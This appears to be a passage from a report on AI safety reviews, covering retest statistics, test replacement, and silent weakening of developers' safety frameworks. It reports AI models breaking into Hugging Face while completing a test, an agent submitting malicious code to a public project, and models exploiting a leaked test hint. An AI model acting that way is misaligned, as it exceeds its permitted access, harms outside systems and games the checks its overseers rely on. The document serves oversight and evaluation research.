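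Anthropic thus kept its verdict but did much of the work that the opposite verdict would have required. This made the subjective judgement less important, because the risk of sabotage would be examined even if Anthropic was wrong about the threshold. It also gave outsiders an argument to criticise, which is more useful to them than only being told that the model had not crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that includes risk reports covering all its released models.

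When OpenAI has the same kind of doubt, it acts as if the model has crossed the threshold. It tightened security as soon as it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It also treats Astra as High for biological and chemical risks, though it suspects that two of the three tests supporting that rating have become too easy to be informative. It says that laboratory studies might change its mind.

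OpenAI's approach is safer when a threshold triggers several protections, because all of them take effect. Anthropic's is less burdensome when the main consequence is a report. But if the developer writes the report whatever the tests show, the threshold has little effect, and people may stop maintaining the tests behind it. The report also needs its own standard, or reviewers will have replaced a subjective judgement about whether the model crossed the threshold with one about whether the report's argument is good enough.

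### Four questions about new evidence

Reviewers who receive surprising evidence partway through a review can decide what to do with it by asking four questions in order.

1. **Which layer does it bear on?** The evidence may concern the harm, the threshold, the test, the pass rule or the safeguard. Reviewers should name the layer and leave the others alone unless they have a separate reason to change them.
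2. **Does it show danger or a faulty test?** A faulty test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so reviewers should usually repair and repeat it before they draw a conclusion.
3. **Can release wait?** If it can, reviewers should hold the model while they check the evidence. If delay would itself cause serious harm, they can release the model to fewer people or with some abilities switched off.
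4. **Should the change bind this model or only the next?** It should bind this one if ignoring the evidence could make the verdict wrong. An improvement that merely makes the test cheaper or more precise can wait.

The first two questions can have more than one answer. The Hugging Face break-in showed that some models would attack outside systems while trying to complete a test, which is evidence of danger. It also showed that the test environment was too weak to contain them. OpenAI therefore had to both train its models to respect limits and strengthen the isolation around them.

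During the Astra review, experts found a fault in testing that exaggerated the danger. Astra's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public one. The experts then asked Astra to try the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. This second test confirmed a real ability that they would have missed if they had simply thrown out the first result. It also meant they didn't have to count that result, which would have given anyone who doubted the Critical rating a good objection.

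Holding back a release does not protect anyone from a model that is dangerous inside the company. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before any customer could use them. A reviewer who suspects this kind of danger also has to consider pausing training and internal use, as OpenAI did.

Reviewers can sometimes avoid choosing between old and new criteria by applying both. Before it tested Astra, OpenAI had planned to replace two of its three tests for Critical biological ability. It ran the old tests one last time anyway, and Astra scored below the limit on both the old and new versions, so the replacement could not have decided the rating.

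The table applies the questions to Heron 2, the invented model from the criteria sheet. The sheet's reopening clause still determines who may approve a change.

| New evidence | Layer | Danger or faulty test? | Can release wait? | Which model does the change bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher finds a new way past the filter that works in 200 of 1,000 attempts | Safeguard | Danger | Yes, while the developer repairs the filter | Heron 2 |
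| Slow servers cut off 15 of the 50 hacking tasks before the four hours were up | Test | Faulty test, which made Heron 2 look safer | Yes, for a few days while testers repeat those tasks | Heron 2 |
| A new study suggests that tasks with eight hours each would predict real attacks slightly better | Test | Neither; the current test still works | No need to wait | The next model |

### Tightening faster than loosening

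Reviewers should be able to tighten a criterion faster, and on weaker evidence, than they can loosen one. Suppose each week's delay to Heron 2 causes a loss of 1 unit, and releasing it with a serious flaw would cause a loss of 100. The day before release, someone reports such a flaw, and the reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the report is right. Releasing the model has an expected loss of 5 units. Waiting a week to check loses 1, so they should wait if the check is likely to settle the matter. Even a 2% chance would justify the week's delay.

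The same numbers make it harder to justify loosening a rule. Suppose the developer asks the reviewers to drop a safeguard. Keeping it means a loss of 1 unit a week, and dropping it by mistake would mean a loss of 100. If another week would show whether the safeguard is necessary, the reviewers should keep it unless they are already more than 99% sure that it isn't. They also have reason to examine such requests closely, because the people who ask for looser rules usually profit from the release.

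OpenAI's rules already demand more evidence for relaxing safeguards than for responding to a possible danger. If a severe risk develops quickly, its safety group can use a fast track. But if OpenAI wants to lower its safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones, it must rigorously confirm the facts, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. The rule for alarms during training is similar. When a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

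Critics can object that such a system keeps getting stricter, because every scare adds a restriction and few people have both the evidence and the motive to remove one. The earlier limit of 10 out of 50 hacking tasks passed a dangerous model about 8% of the time and blocked a safe one about 12% of the time. If reviewers lower the limit by one task after each of three scares, the new limit of 7 passes the dangerous model less than 1% of the time but blocks the safe one 48% of the time. Each change looks small, so reviewers can reach that rate without anyone having decided that it is acceptable.

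This hurts people who do security work as well as developers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate security work. Defenders often need to demonstrate that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it. According to the system card, Astra completed 92% of such tasks for users with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted security organisations, and 2.4% under the standard safeguards.

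The ratchet is a good reason to make quick restrictions temporary. In the Heron 2 example, a 5% chance of a flaw justified waiting one week, but if the check took ten weeks, the loss from the delay would be 10 units, while the expected harm from the flaw would still be 5. Weak evidence therefore supports a short hold but not a permanent rule. For example, reviewers could let any quick restriction last 30 days. Extending it would require the same quality of evidence they demand for loosening a restriction, and a decision by someone other than the person who imposed it.

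The hold on OpenAI's large training run worked roughly like this, because the company lifted it once its new security requirements were in place. The condition for lifting the limits on access to Astra is vaguer. OpenAI told Fortune that it would widen access when it was confident that the model had "the right calibration", but did not say what would meet that standard.

An expiry date will not remove the problem entirely. Someone who lets a restriction lapse may take the blame for a later attack, while few people will notice the legitimate work blocked by renewing it for another month. Reviewers could make this more visible by publishing, with each renewal, how much of that work the restriction had blocked. AI developers also face strong commercial pressure to loosen their rules. In February 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities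 outran the company's control over them.

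## Repeating or replacing a test without biasing the verdict

OpenAI changed several tests during the Astra review, and most reviews will need to do something similar. Reviewers have good reason to test again when a test becomes too easy, its answers leak, or a server fails halfway through a run. But a second test also gives the model a second chance. If reviewers decide whether to use it after seeing the first score, they change the model's odds of passing, even when the new test is sound.

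### How extra chances change the odds

Take the earlier test of 50 hacking tasks with a limit of 10, and a dangerous model slightly closer to the line than before, which solves each task with probability 0.25. Its chance of passing is the chance that it solves anywhere from 0 to 10 tasks:

P(pass) = Σ C(50, *k*) × 0.25^*k* × 0.75^(50−*k*), for *k* = 0 to 10, which is about 0.26

Now suppose the developer may try up to three such tests, with new tasks each time, and one pass is enough. Reviewers then block the model only if it fails all three, which has a probability of about 0.74³, or 0.40, so the model passes about 60% of the time.

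Retesting after a failure can bias the verdict even if nobody cheats. A team that believes in its model will put a failure down to bad luck, and for a safe model that is often correct. A safe model that solves 15% of tasks fails a single test 12% of the time and almost never fails three in a row. But the extra chances raise the safe model's pass rate by 12 percentage points and the dangerous model's by 34.

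Anxious reviewers can make the opposite mistake by demanding that a model pass all three tests. The safe model passes each test with probability 0.88 and all three with probability 0.88³, or about 0.68, so the reviewers would block it nearly a third of the time.

| Rule | Dangerous model (25%) passes | Reviewers block the safe model (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| One test, limit 10 | 26% | 12% |
| Any one of three tests, limit 10 | 60% | 0.2% |
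| All three tests, limit 10 | 2% | 32% |
| All 150 tasks counted together, limit 30 | 9% | 4% |

The last rule makes both errors rarer than a single test does. A developer that thinks its model was unlucky can therefore have it tested again, as long as the first score still counts. These figures assume that the three tests are equally hard and that success on one task does not affect success on the next. If the tests shared many tasks, the model would get less of a second chance. If they differed in difficulty, a developer allowed to choose among them could gain even more.

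OpenAI used a mild form of the strict rule for one of Astra's biology tests. It ran two versions of the model, which scored 0.40 and 0.35, and put the higher score in its table. Using the higher score makes a false alarm slightly more likely, but it made no difference here because both scores were below the limit of 0.60.

### Planning to look more than once

Medical researchers have studied the same problem since the 1940s, because they have good reasons to check a trial's results before it ends. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* points out that it may be unethical to continue a trial if the drug clearly works. But a trial at the usual 5% significance level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two treatments that are really the same, and each extra look at the data adds to that chance.

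*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) shows how much repeated looks at a trial's data raise the chance of a false positive. With equally spaced looks, each at the 5% level, the chance is 8% after two looks, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred. Five separate trials would give about a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The chance is lower for five looks at one trial because each look includes the patients from the one before.

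Researchers can keep the total at 5% by dividing it among the looks, a method called alpha spending (alpha is the permitted rate of false positives). *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* compares alpha to $5 in a bank account, from which a trial might spend $1 at each early look and keep $2 for the end. The same article puts the error from four unadjusted looks at about 20% by adding 5% four times, but the 1978 figure is 13%.

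There are two classic ways to set the hurdles. Let *Z* be the difference between the treatments, scaled by its margin of error. In the notation of *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, the trial stops at look *k* if *Z* reaches *u*ₖ, where:

- Pocock's rule sets *u*ₖ = *c*
- O'Brien and Fleming's rule sets *u*ₖ = *c*/√*I*ₖ

*I*ₖ is the amount of information collected so far, which grows with the number of patients, and each rule has its own constant *c*. With five looks and a total false-positive rate of 5%, Pocock's rule requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires a p-value below about 0.000005 at the first look, 0.008 at the third and 0.041 at the last. Their rule allows a trial to stop early only on very strong evidence, and keeps the final threshold close to the usual 0.05.

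Regulators accept much bigger changes during a trial if the company plans them. The FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs allows a company to change the number of patients, drop a dose or even choose between endpoints based on early results. The company has to specify the rule beforehand and show that it controls false positives. The rule can also set later thresholds using data from the trial. *Type I error control and interim monitoring for co-primary hypotheses* describes a formula for a trial of antibodies in outpatients with Covid-19. The formula recalculates these thresholds from the precision of the results, but never restores alpha that the trial has already used.

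AI reviewers could do the same with retests, where the error to control is passing a dangerous model. To allow three attempts, they can lower the limit on each from 10 tasks to 8. The dangerous model then has a 25% chance of passing at least one, about the same as with a single test at a limit of 10, and reviewers block the safe model about 4% of the time. Counting all 150 tasks together is still better, but the lower limit saves time by letting a developer stop after its first pass.

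Reviewers might prefer to keep adding tasks until the answer is clear. Abraham Wald developed such a procedure in the 1940s, and manufacturers used it for wartime quality control. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, one reason it never became common in clinical trials may be that it can fail to reach a decision when a treatment's effect falls between the two hypotheses. Testing could likewise go on for a long time if a model solves 20% of tasks, halfway between the rates for safe and dangerous models, so reviewers would need to decide in advance on a maximum number of tasks and what happens when they reach it.

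### Changing what counts after the results are in

Planning works only if people report what they planned to measure. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared the outcomes reported in trials in five leading medical journals with those the researchers had registered or written into their protocols. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to send the journal a correction letter. The journals published 23 of the letters.

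*Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that researchers in the trials left out 354 outcomes they had promised to report and added 357 they had not planned, without saying so. That is more than five of each per trial. These counts combine main and minor outcomes, so many of the switches probably did not affect a trial's conclusion. Still, all five journals had endorsed a reporting standard meant to prevent this, and someone reading only the articles would not have known about the switches.

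A system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model, gives similar opportunities for bias, since the developer chooses which tests to include. OpenAI named the hacking tests it had retired before the Astra release. It explained that two had become too easy, but it dropped a third, VulnLMP, simply in favour of newer tests and expert assessments. Outsiders therefore have no Astra score on VulnLMP to compare with earlier models' scores. The omission cannot have made Astra look much safer, because OpenAI gave it the highest risk rating anyway. If a model had fallen just short of that rating, readers would have good reason to ask what the dropped test would have shown.

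Scoring can also change. Between its reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed how it scored ExploitBench, one of its public hacking tests, and the change raised scores slightly. OpenAI disclosed this and warned that figures from different system cards are generally not comparable. A reader who compared the two reports' scores directly would mistake the effect of the new scoring for progress.

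### Faults that someone finds only after a failure

In the earlier case of the leaked answers, the developer looked for flaws only after its model had failed. This can substantially raise a model's chance of passing. Suppose half of all test runs contain some small fault, such as a slow server or a badly worded task, and reviewers search for faults only when a model fails. The dangerous model has a 26% chance of passing the first test. If it fails, it has a 50% chance of getting a retest, which it again has a 26% chance of passing. Its overall chance of passing rises to 36%, even though every fault was real and every retest was fair.

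Someone who does not know the score should check every run for faults and decide which runs to void. A void run doesn't count, even if the model was doing well in it. If only a few tasks were faulty, testers should repeat just those tasks and use the new results, whatever they are.

A deviation log makes it possible to check this later. It lists every departure from the plan, when someone found it and whether that person had seen the score. An entry for Heron 2 might read:

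> 9 March: the server failed during task 31. The tester noticed before scoring and repeated the task with the same settings and the full four hours again. The judge approved the repeat without seeing any results.

OpenAI keeps a public change log for Astra's system card. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because of a misconfiguration. The log entry doesn't give the old scores or describe the error, so readers can't tell whether the change was large.

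UK AISI faced a more consequential error that autumn. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI announced that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Leaving that run out was reasonable, and because AISI disclosed it, readers who disagree can count it as a failure and get 11 out of 12.

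The models had also started with more access than the testers intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes the technical report's explanation that a mistake in the router's setup let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. The models could therefore reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but their position resembled that of an attacker who already had a foothold.

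This error affects some conclusions much more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run even with the extra access, so the gap between it and the two newer models is still informative. The results also show that the newer models could take over a well-protected network from a foothold, but they are much weaker evidence that the models could have gained that foothold themselves. UK AISI considers the results to support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the part about carrying out a new "end-to-end" attack on a hardened target. But the error removed much of the first stage of such an attack, so the 23 successes in 23 completed runs are weaker support than they appear. OpenAI had other evidence for the rating, including Astra's attacks on a real browser and operating system.

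UK AISI published the error together with the result and explained which way it skewed the result. It plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. A reviewer whose verdict depended on the first stage would need those separate tests before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, only a few days before OpenAI launched it. But a typical run took about 15 hours, so testers who ran several copies of a corrected range at once could probably have repeated the tests in a few days.

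Setup errors can also make a model look weaker than it is. SecurityBrief UK reported that some runs in another UK AISI exercise had faults that may have made the task harder. Reviewers who investigate only surprisingly good scores would miss such faults.

### Carrying the limit over to a new test

Sometimes a test can't be repaired. It may be saturated, meaning that new models solve nearly everything and their scores no longer differ. Its answers may have leaked, or its design may give clues to them. In one of OpenAI's old biology tests, models had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of its model had worked out that exactly one would, because the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". A model that knew this could expect to score about 20% by guessing, and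 the limit was 30%.

Reviewers who replace a test also need a new limit, and the old number will usually be wrong. They can find the equivalent by linking, a method from educational testing, where examiners use it to make scores on different versions of an exam comparable:

1. Choose several older models whose scores on the old test fall on both sides of the limit. Leave out the model under review, so that its own score cannot affect the new limit.
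2. Run these reference models on both tests several times, with the same tools, time and elicitation effort.
3. Find the new score that corresponds to the old limit, and fix it before the model under review takes the new test.
4. Run the model under review on both tests, and publish both results with the reason for the replacement.
5. Record anything that departed from the plan in the deviation log.

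A saturated test is still useful for the first two steps, because weaker models have not saturated it. Here are invented scores for six reference models on two tests of 50 tasks each:

| Reference model | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| New test | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 15 |

The new test is harder. A straight line fitted to the scores gives new score ≈ 0.82 × old score − 1.5, so 10 on the old test corresponds to about 6.7 on the new one. Cautious reviewers would round this down and set the limit at 6. If they kept the limit at 10 because it looked like the same standard, they would in effect raise the old limit to 14, and the dangerous model from the earlier example would pass about three times in four.

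The link is only as accurate as the scores used to make it. A model that solves a fifth of tasks on average might solve 7 in one run of 50 and 13 in another, so with one run per model the new limit could easily be off by a task or two. If answers to the old test have leaked and the reference models have memorised some of them, a score of 10 on that test reflects less real ability than it used to, and the link will set the new limit too low. Reviewers can avoid this by using models trained before the leak.

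UK AISI has run a comparison on the scale that linking requires. In the exercise with the faulty runs, it tested seven models on both an existing simulated network and a new one, for a total of 122 runs, or eight or nine per model on each network if divided evenly. One agent in the exercise submitted malicious code to a public software project while trying to solve the task, so such comparisons also need their own precautions.

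### The second ExploitBench

OpenAI did part of this when it began to doubt ExploitBench. The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, and earns credit for each step towards running its own code. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning effort.

OpenAI suspected that this result came partly from memory. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

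There is little to object to in how OpenAI replaced the test, although it built the new one after seeing the old score, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. OpenAI made the change because of a problem with the test itself, the transcript supports that reason, and OpenAI published the old result next to the new one. A company hoping to avoid the Critical rating could have used the suspected leak to dismiss the perfect score. OpenAI instead tested Astra on flaws it could not have memorised, and Astra still showed the ability.

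But OpenAI did not link the two tests. Its system card gives no pass limit for either, so there was no limit to carry over. The published comparison also covers only Astra and Sol, and two models are too few to show how scores on one test correspond to scores on the other. Astra's perfect score doesn't help, because a much stronger model would have scored the same. To use the new version as a pass-or-fail test, OpenAI would need results from several weaker models on both tests.

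### When the new test measures a different ability

Linking assumes that both tests measure roughly the same thing. Suppose models must exploit known flaws in the old test and find unknown flaws in the new one. Two models might each solve 10 of the old tasks, while the first solves 4 of the new tasks and the second solves 14. Reviewers could still draw a line through the reference models' scores, but the resulting limit would depend on which models they chose. More models like the first would lower the limit, and more like the second would raise it.

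Reviewers can check for this by linking the tests separately for each developer's models. If the resulting limits are far apart, or the models rank very differently on the two tests, there is no single equivalent score. Even a good link can't show that the old limit was right. If 10 tasks was too lenient, the linked limit will be too.

Two of UK AISI's simulated networks show how hard it can be to compare a new test with an earlier one. In the earlier network, The Last Ones, testers planted a 32-step route for the attacker and could measure progress along it. UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The later network, Zero Energy, has no planted route. It is meant to test whether models can find their own way in, according to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute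 considers it significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say precisely how much. The results so far don't settle this, because Sol never succeeded and the two newer models always did, so there are no intermediate scores to match with a number of steps on The Last Ones.

In such cases, reviewers have to set the new limit from the threat model, as they did for the original test, and treat it as a new criterion rather than a translation of the old one. A developer that wanted to use Zero Energy in a release decision would need to settle, before its next model's first run, how many successful break-ins out of twelve are too many.

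## Revising a published safety framework between reviews

The criteria sheet for a single review takes its harms, thresholds and safeguards from the developer's safety framework, which the company can revise at any time. The gap between two reviews is a good time to revise it, because no verdict depends on the wording then. But outsiders may miss the change, and a model that "met the framework" this year may have met an easier version than last year's model did.

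### Counting silent revisions

A silent revision is a material change to a framework that the developer does not identify when explaining the revision. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how common such changes are. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 framework files from twelve developers, along with the changelogs, marked-up texts and announcements that explained their revisions. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. The main results come from the 12 pairs that Zhu traced in full.

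Zhu analyzed individual commitments, meaning statements that the developer does, will or may do something. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. New commitments counted as additions. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how binding it is (for example, by replacing "we will" with "we may"), what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Renumbering a section did not count as material.

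Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the developer's account alone. An announced change is one that the account identifies along with its direction. If the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it, the change is partially announced. Anything else is silent. There are two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

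lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it moved from version 2.2 of its policy to version 3.0. It announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The rate of unannounced changes is therefore 67% (58/86) on the strict count, which includes partially announced changes, and 31% (27/86) on the lenient count, which excludes them.

Eight of the 12 traced revisions came with an account, and together they contained 392 material changes. Of these, 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's. These four changes show how the coding worked:

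| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | The developer's account | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Do not release a model rated high-risk | Release it only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower | Stated the change | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
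| Google DeepMind | Threshold: AI progress speeds up substantially, "e.g. 2x" | The same, without the number | Said it had "sharpened" its definitions | Partially announced |
| OpenAI | Continue to give outside researchers and governments access | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No mention | Silent |

In all four cases the developer weakened the commitment. Across the 12 traced revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. Where the developer had published an account of the revision, 70% of these changes were missing from it on the strict reading, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened commitments.

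Longer explanations did not help much. In more than 14,000 words explaining version 3.0, Anthropic never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. xAI published no explanation of any of its four revisions, one of which replaced a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a test with a general statement about acceptable risk.

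Developers also replaced nine files without changing the version number. Most of the changes were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of version 1.1 of its framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones.

### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model assisted with the first round, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. Claude models also did the reliability checks: three fresh runs of the whole coding, a blind recoding of 249 disputed entries, and a second coding of 50 entries by two other versions of Claude. Anthropic makes Claude, and 165 of the 392 changes are to Anthropic's own policy. Nothing suggests that the models' coding favoured the company, but human coders, or another company's models, would have been a better check.

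The models' codes matched Zhu's well on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes. They matched much less well on whether a developer had announced a change, where agreement for the two second coders fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The lenient rate also depended heavily on how Zhu applied the coding rules. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

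The finding that developers leave weakenings unannounced more often than strengthenings is the least robust of the main results. On the lenient reading, the two rates are nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. On the strict reading, much of the gap comes from Google DeepMind, which fully announced none of its 23 weakenings. Without that company, Zhu's figures are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. Zhu thinks the pattern fits organisations that publicise what they add more than what they loosen, but does not infer that anyone intended to conceal changes.

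The 75% figure includes changes that made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another, which Zhu counted as weakenings. Leaving out these mixed cases lowers the share to 70%. The figure also excludes 173 new commitments. With them included, weakenings make up a little under half of all material changes. Every commitment counts equally, so a promise to pause training has the same weight as a promise to hold a meeting.

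The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. On the strict reading, 49% of the changes are silent when counted by section instead of by commitment. Zhu has no comparable figures for other industries' safety rules, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusually bad at reporting changes. The study does establish fairly well that a developer's summary is a poor guide to what it changed.

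### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

A developer can disclose a change fully and still make it at the wrong time. In May 2025, Anthropic was preparing to introduce ASL-3, a set of stronger protections for models that might give dangerous help with weapons. ASL-3 includes a security standard that specifies which kinds of attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights.

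On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to this standard. The old footnote explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor, explained it in a changelog and published a copy of the policy with every edit marked. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4.

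Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. Greenblatt also doubted that the change was minor, because the excluded group seemed to include anyone with access to systems that process the weights, which might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own staff may not be able to stop outsiders. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic justified the change by saying that stolen weights contribute little to the dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. Greenblatt disagreed, because thieves might take a model for other reasons and then spread it widely.

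Anthropic may have been right to relax the standard for insiders. Protecting weights from every trusted engineer is very hard, and a standard that no company can meet is not much use. But Anthropic must have known by mid-May that it would soon have to meet the standard, and it cited no new evidence that insiders were less dangerous than it had thought. It could have kept the old wording, admitted that its protections against insiders fell short, and explained why release was still acceptable. People would then have learned of the weakness from the release decision instead of a footnote.

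In Zhu's study, every revision with a redline, including this one, has a silent revision rate of zero. The measure cannot capture Greenblatt's main objection, which is about timing.

Anthropic had previously loosened a rule after breaking it. In 2024 it completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, disclosed this, and then extended the interval to six months, saying that a tight deadline led to rushed, lower-quality testing. That reason is plausible and came from experience, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had proposed the change before missing the deadline.

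### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

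In the current version, Anthropic repeats its argument that the danger to society depends on every developer's actions. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic replaced some firm promises with new kinds of publication. Risk Reports assess the overall danger from its models and are subject to some outside review, while Frontier Safety Roadmaps set public goals that the company does not treat as binding. Zhu counted 56 weakened, removed or relocated commitments in this revision, 4 strengthened ones and 26 additions.

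Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing personally, defended the move away from "hard commitments" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected it to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

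That is a fair reading of the old text, but it is also an admission that the promise to pause was weaker than it looked. Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example suggests why Anthropic might prefer the new version. If everyone expects a company to abandon its promise once keeping it becomes expensive, the promise does little good. Anthropic chose to promise less, but the same reasoning also supports making the promise harder to abandon, for example by giving an outside body a veto over changes.

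GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such frameworks have become a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. When a leading developer relaxes its framework, lawmakers may lose a model for what to require of other developers. GovAI traces the commitment to pause to Anthropic's first policy, from 2023. Zhu's comparison shows that the company had already softened the commitment in October 2024, a change Zhu coded as silent. Version 2.0 let Anthropic use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately.

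Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a developer can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". His objection is to the company, but it applies well to the reasoning behind version 3.0. Anthropic's argument supports the claim that a careful company may do more good by staying in the race than by dropping out, but not that the resulting level of danger is acceptable, which the old policy promised.

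*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Version 3.1 had made clear that Anthropic could take such a step even when its policy didn't require one. The pause is some support for Karnofsky, since the company acted cautiously without a rule that forced it to. But the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and outsiders have no agreed test for whether it has done so too soon.

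### Competitor clauses and the end of persuasion reviews

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework, which it had first published as a test version in December 2023. It stopped tracking persuasion, the danger that a model might be very good at changing people's minds. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, including that it could cause severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It judged that persuasion risks did not fit these criteria and said it would handle them through usage policies and investigations of misuse.

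The company listed this change openly, and there is a reasonable case for it. Persuasion is hard to measure, and a framework that covers too many risks may not protect well against any of them. But defining severe harm by deaths and financial losses makes it hard for damage to elections or public trust to qualify.

The timing was also poor, because the new framework was dated 15 April and OpenAI released o3, the first model launched under it, the next day. The company must have done most of the testing while the old version was in force. Earlier models had scored only "Medium" for persuasion, which did not block release, so removing the persuasion criterion probably did not change the verdict. If o3 had scored "High", however, OpenAI would have removed the criterion a day before it would have affected the release decision.

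The same revision introduced the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. In the change log, OpenAI described this as clarifying its "focus on marginal risk", meaning the danger that its own model adds to what already exists. OpenAI must meet strict conditions to use the clause, including making a public announcement. But its safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require an announcement for that. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a verdict without OpenAI invoking the clause.

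Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 99% of attacks, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter stops 80%. OpenAI could argue that attackers will use the rival's model, so lowering its own filter to 90% would add little danger. Its filter would still be more protective than the rival's, as the clause requires. But a third developer could then make the same argument, and soon the only minimum would be the least careful company's standard. The condition that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it is the hardest condition to check.

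Other developers have adopted their own versions. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with its competitors' models. Anthropic's clause instead commits it to more caution, but only in narrow circumstances, when waiting would harm the company least. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

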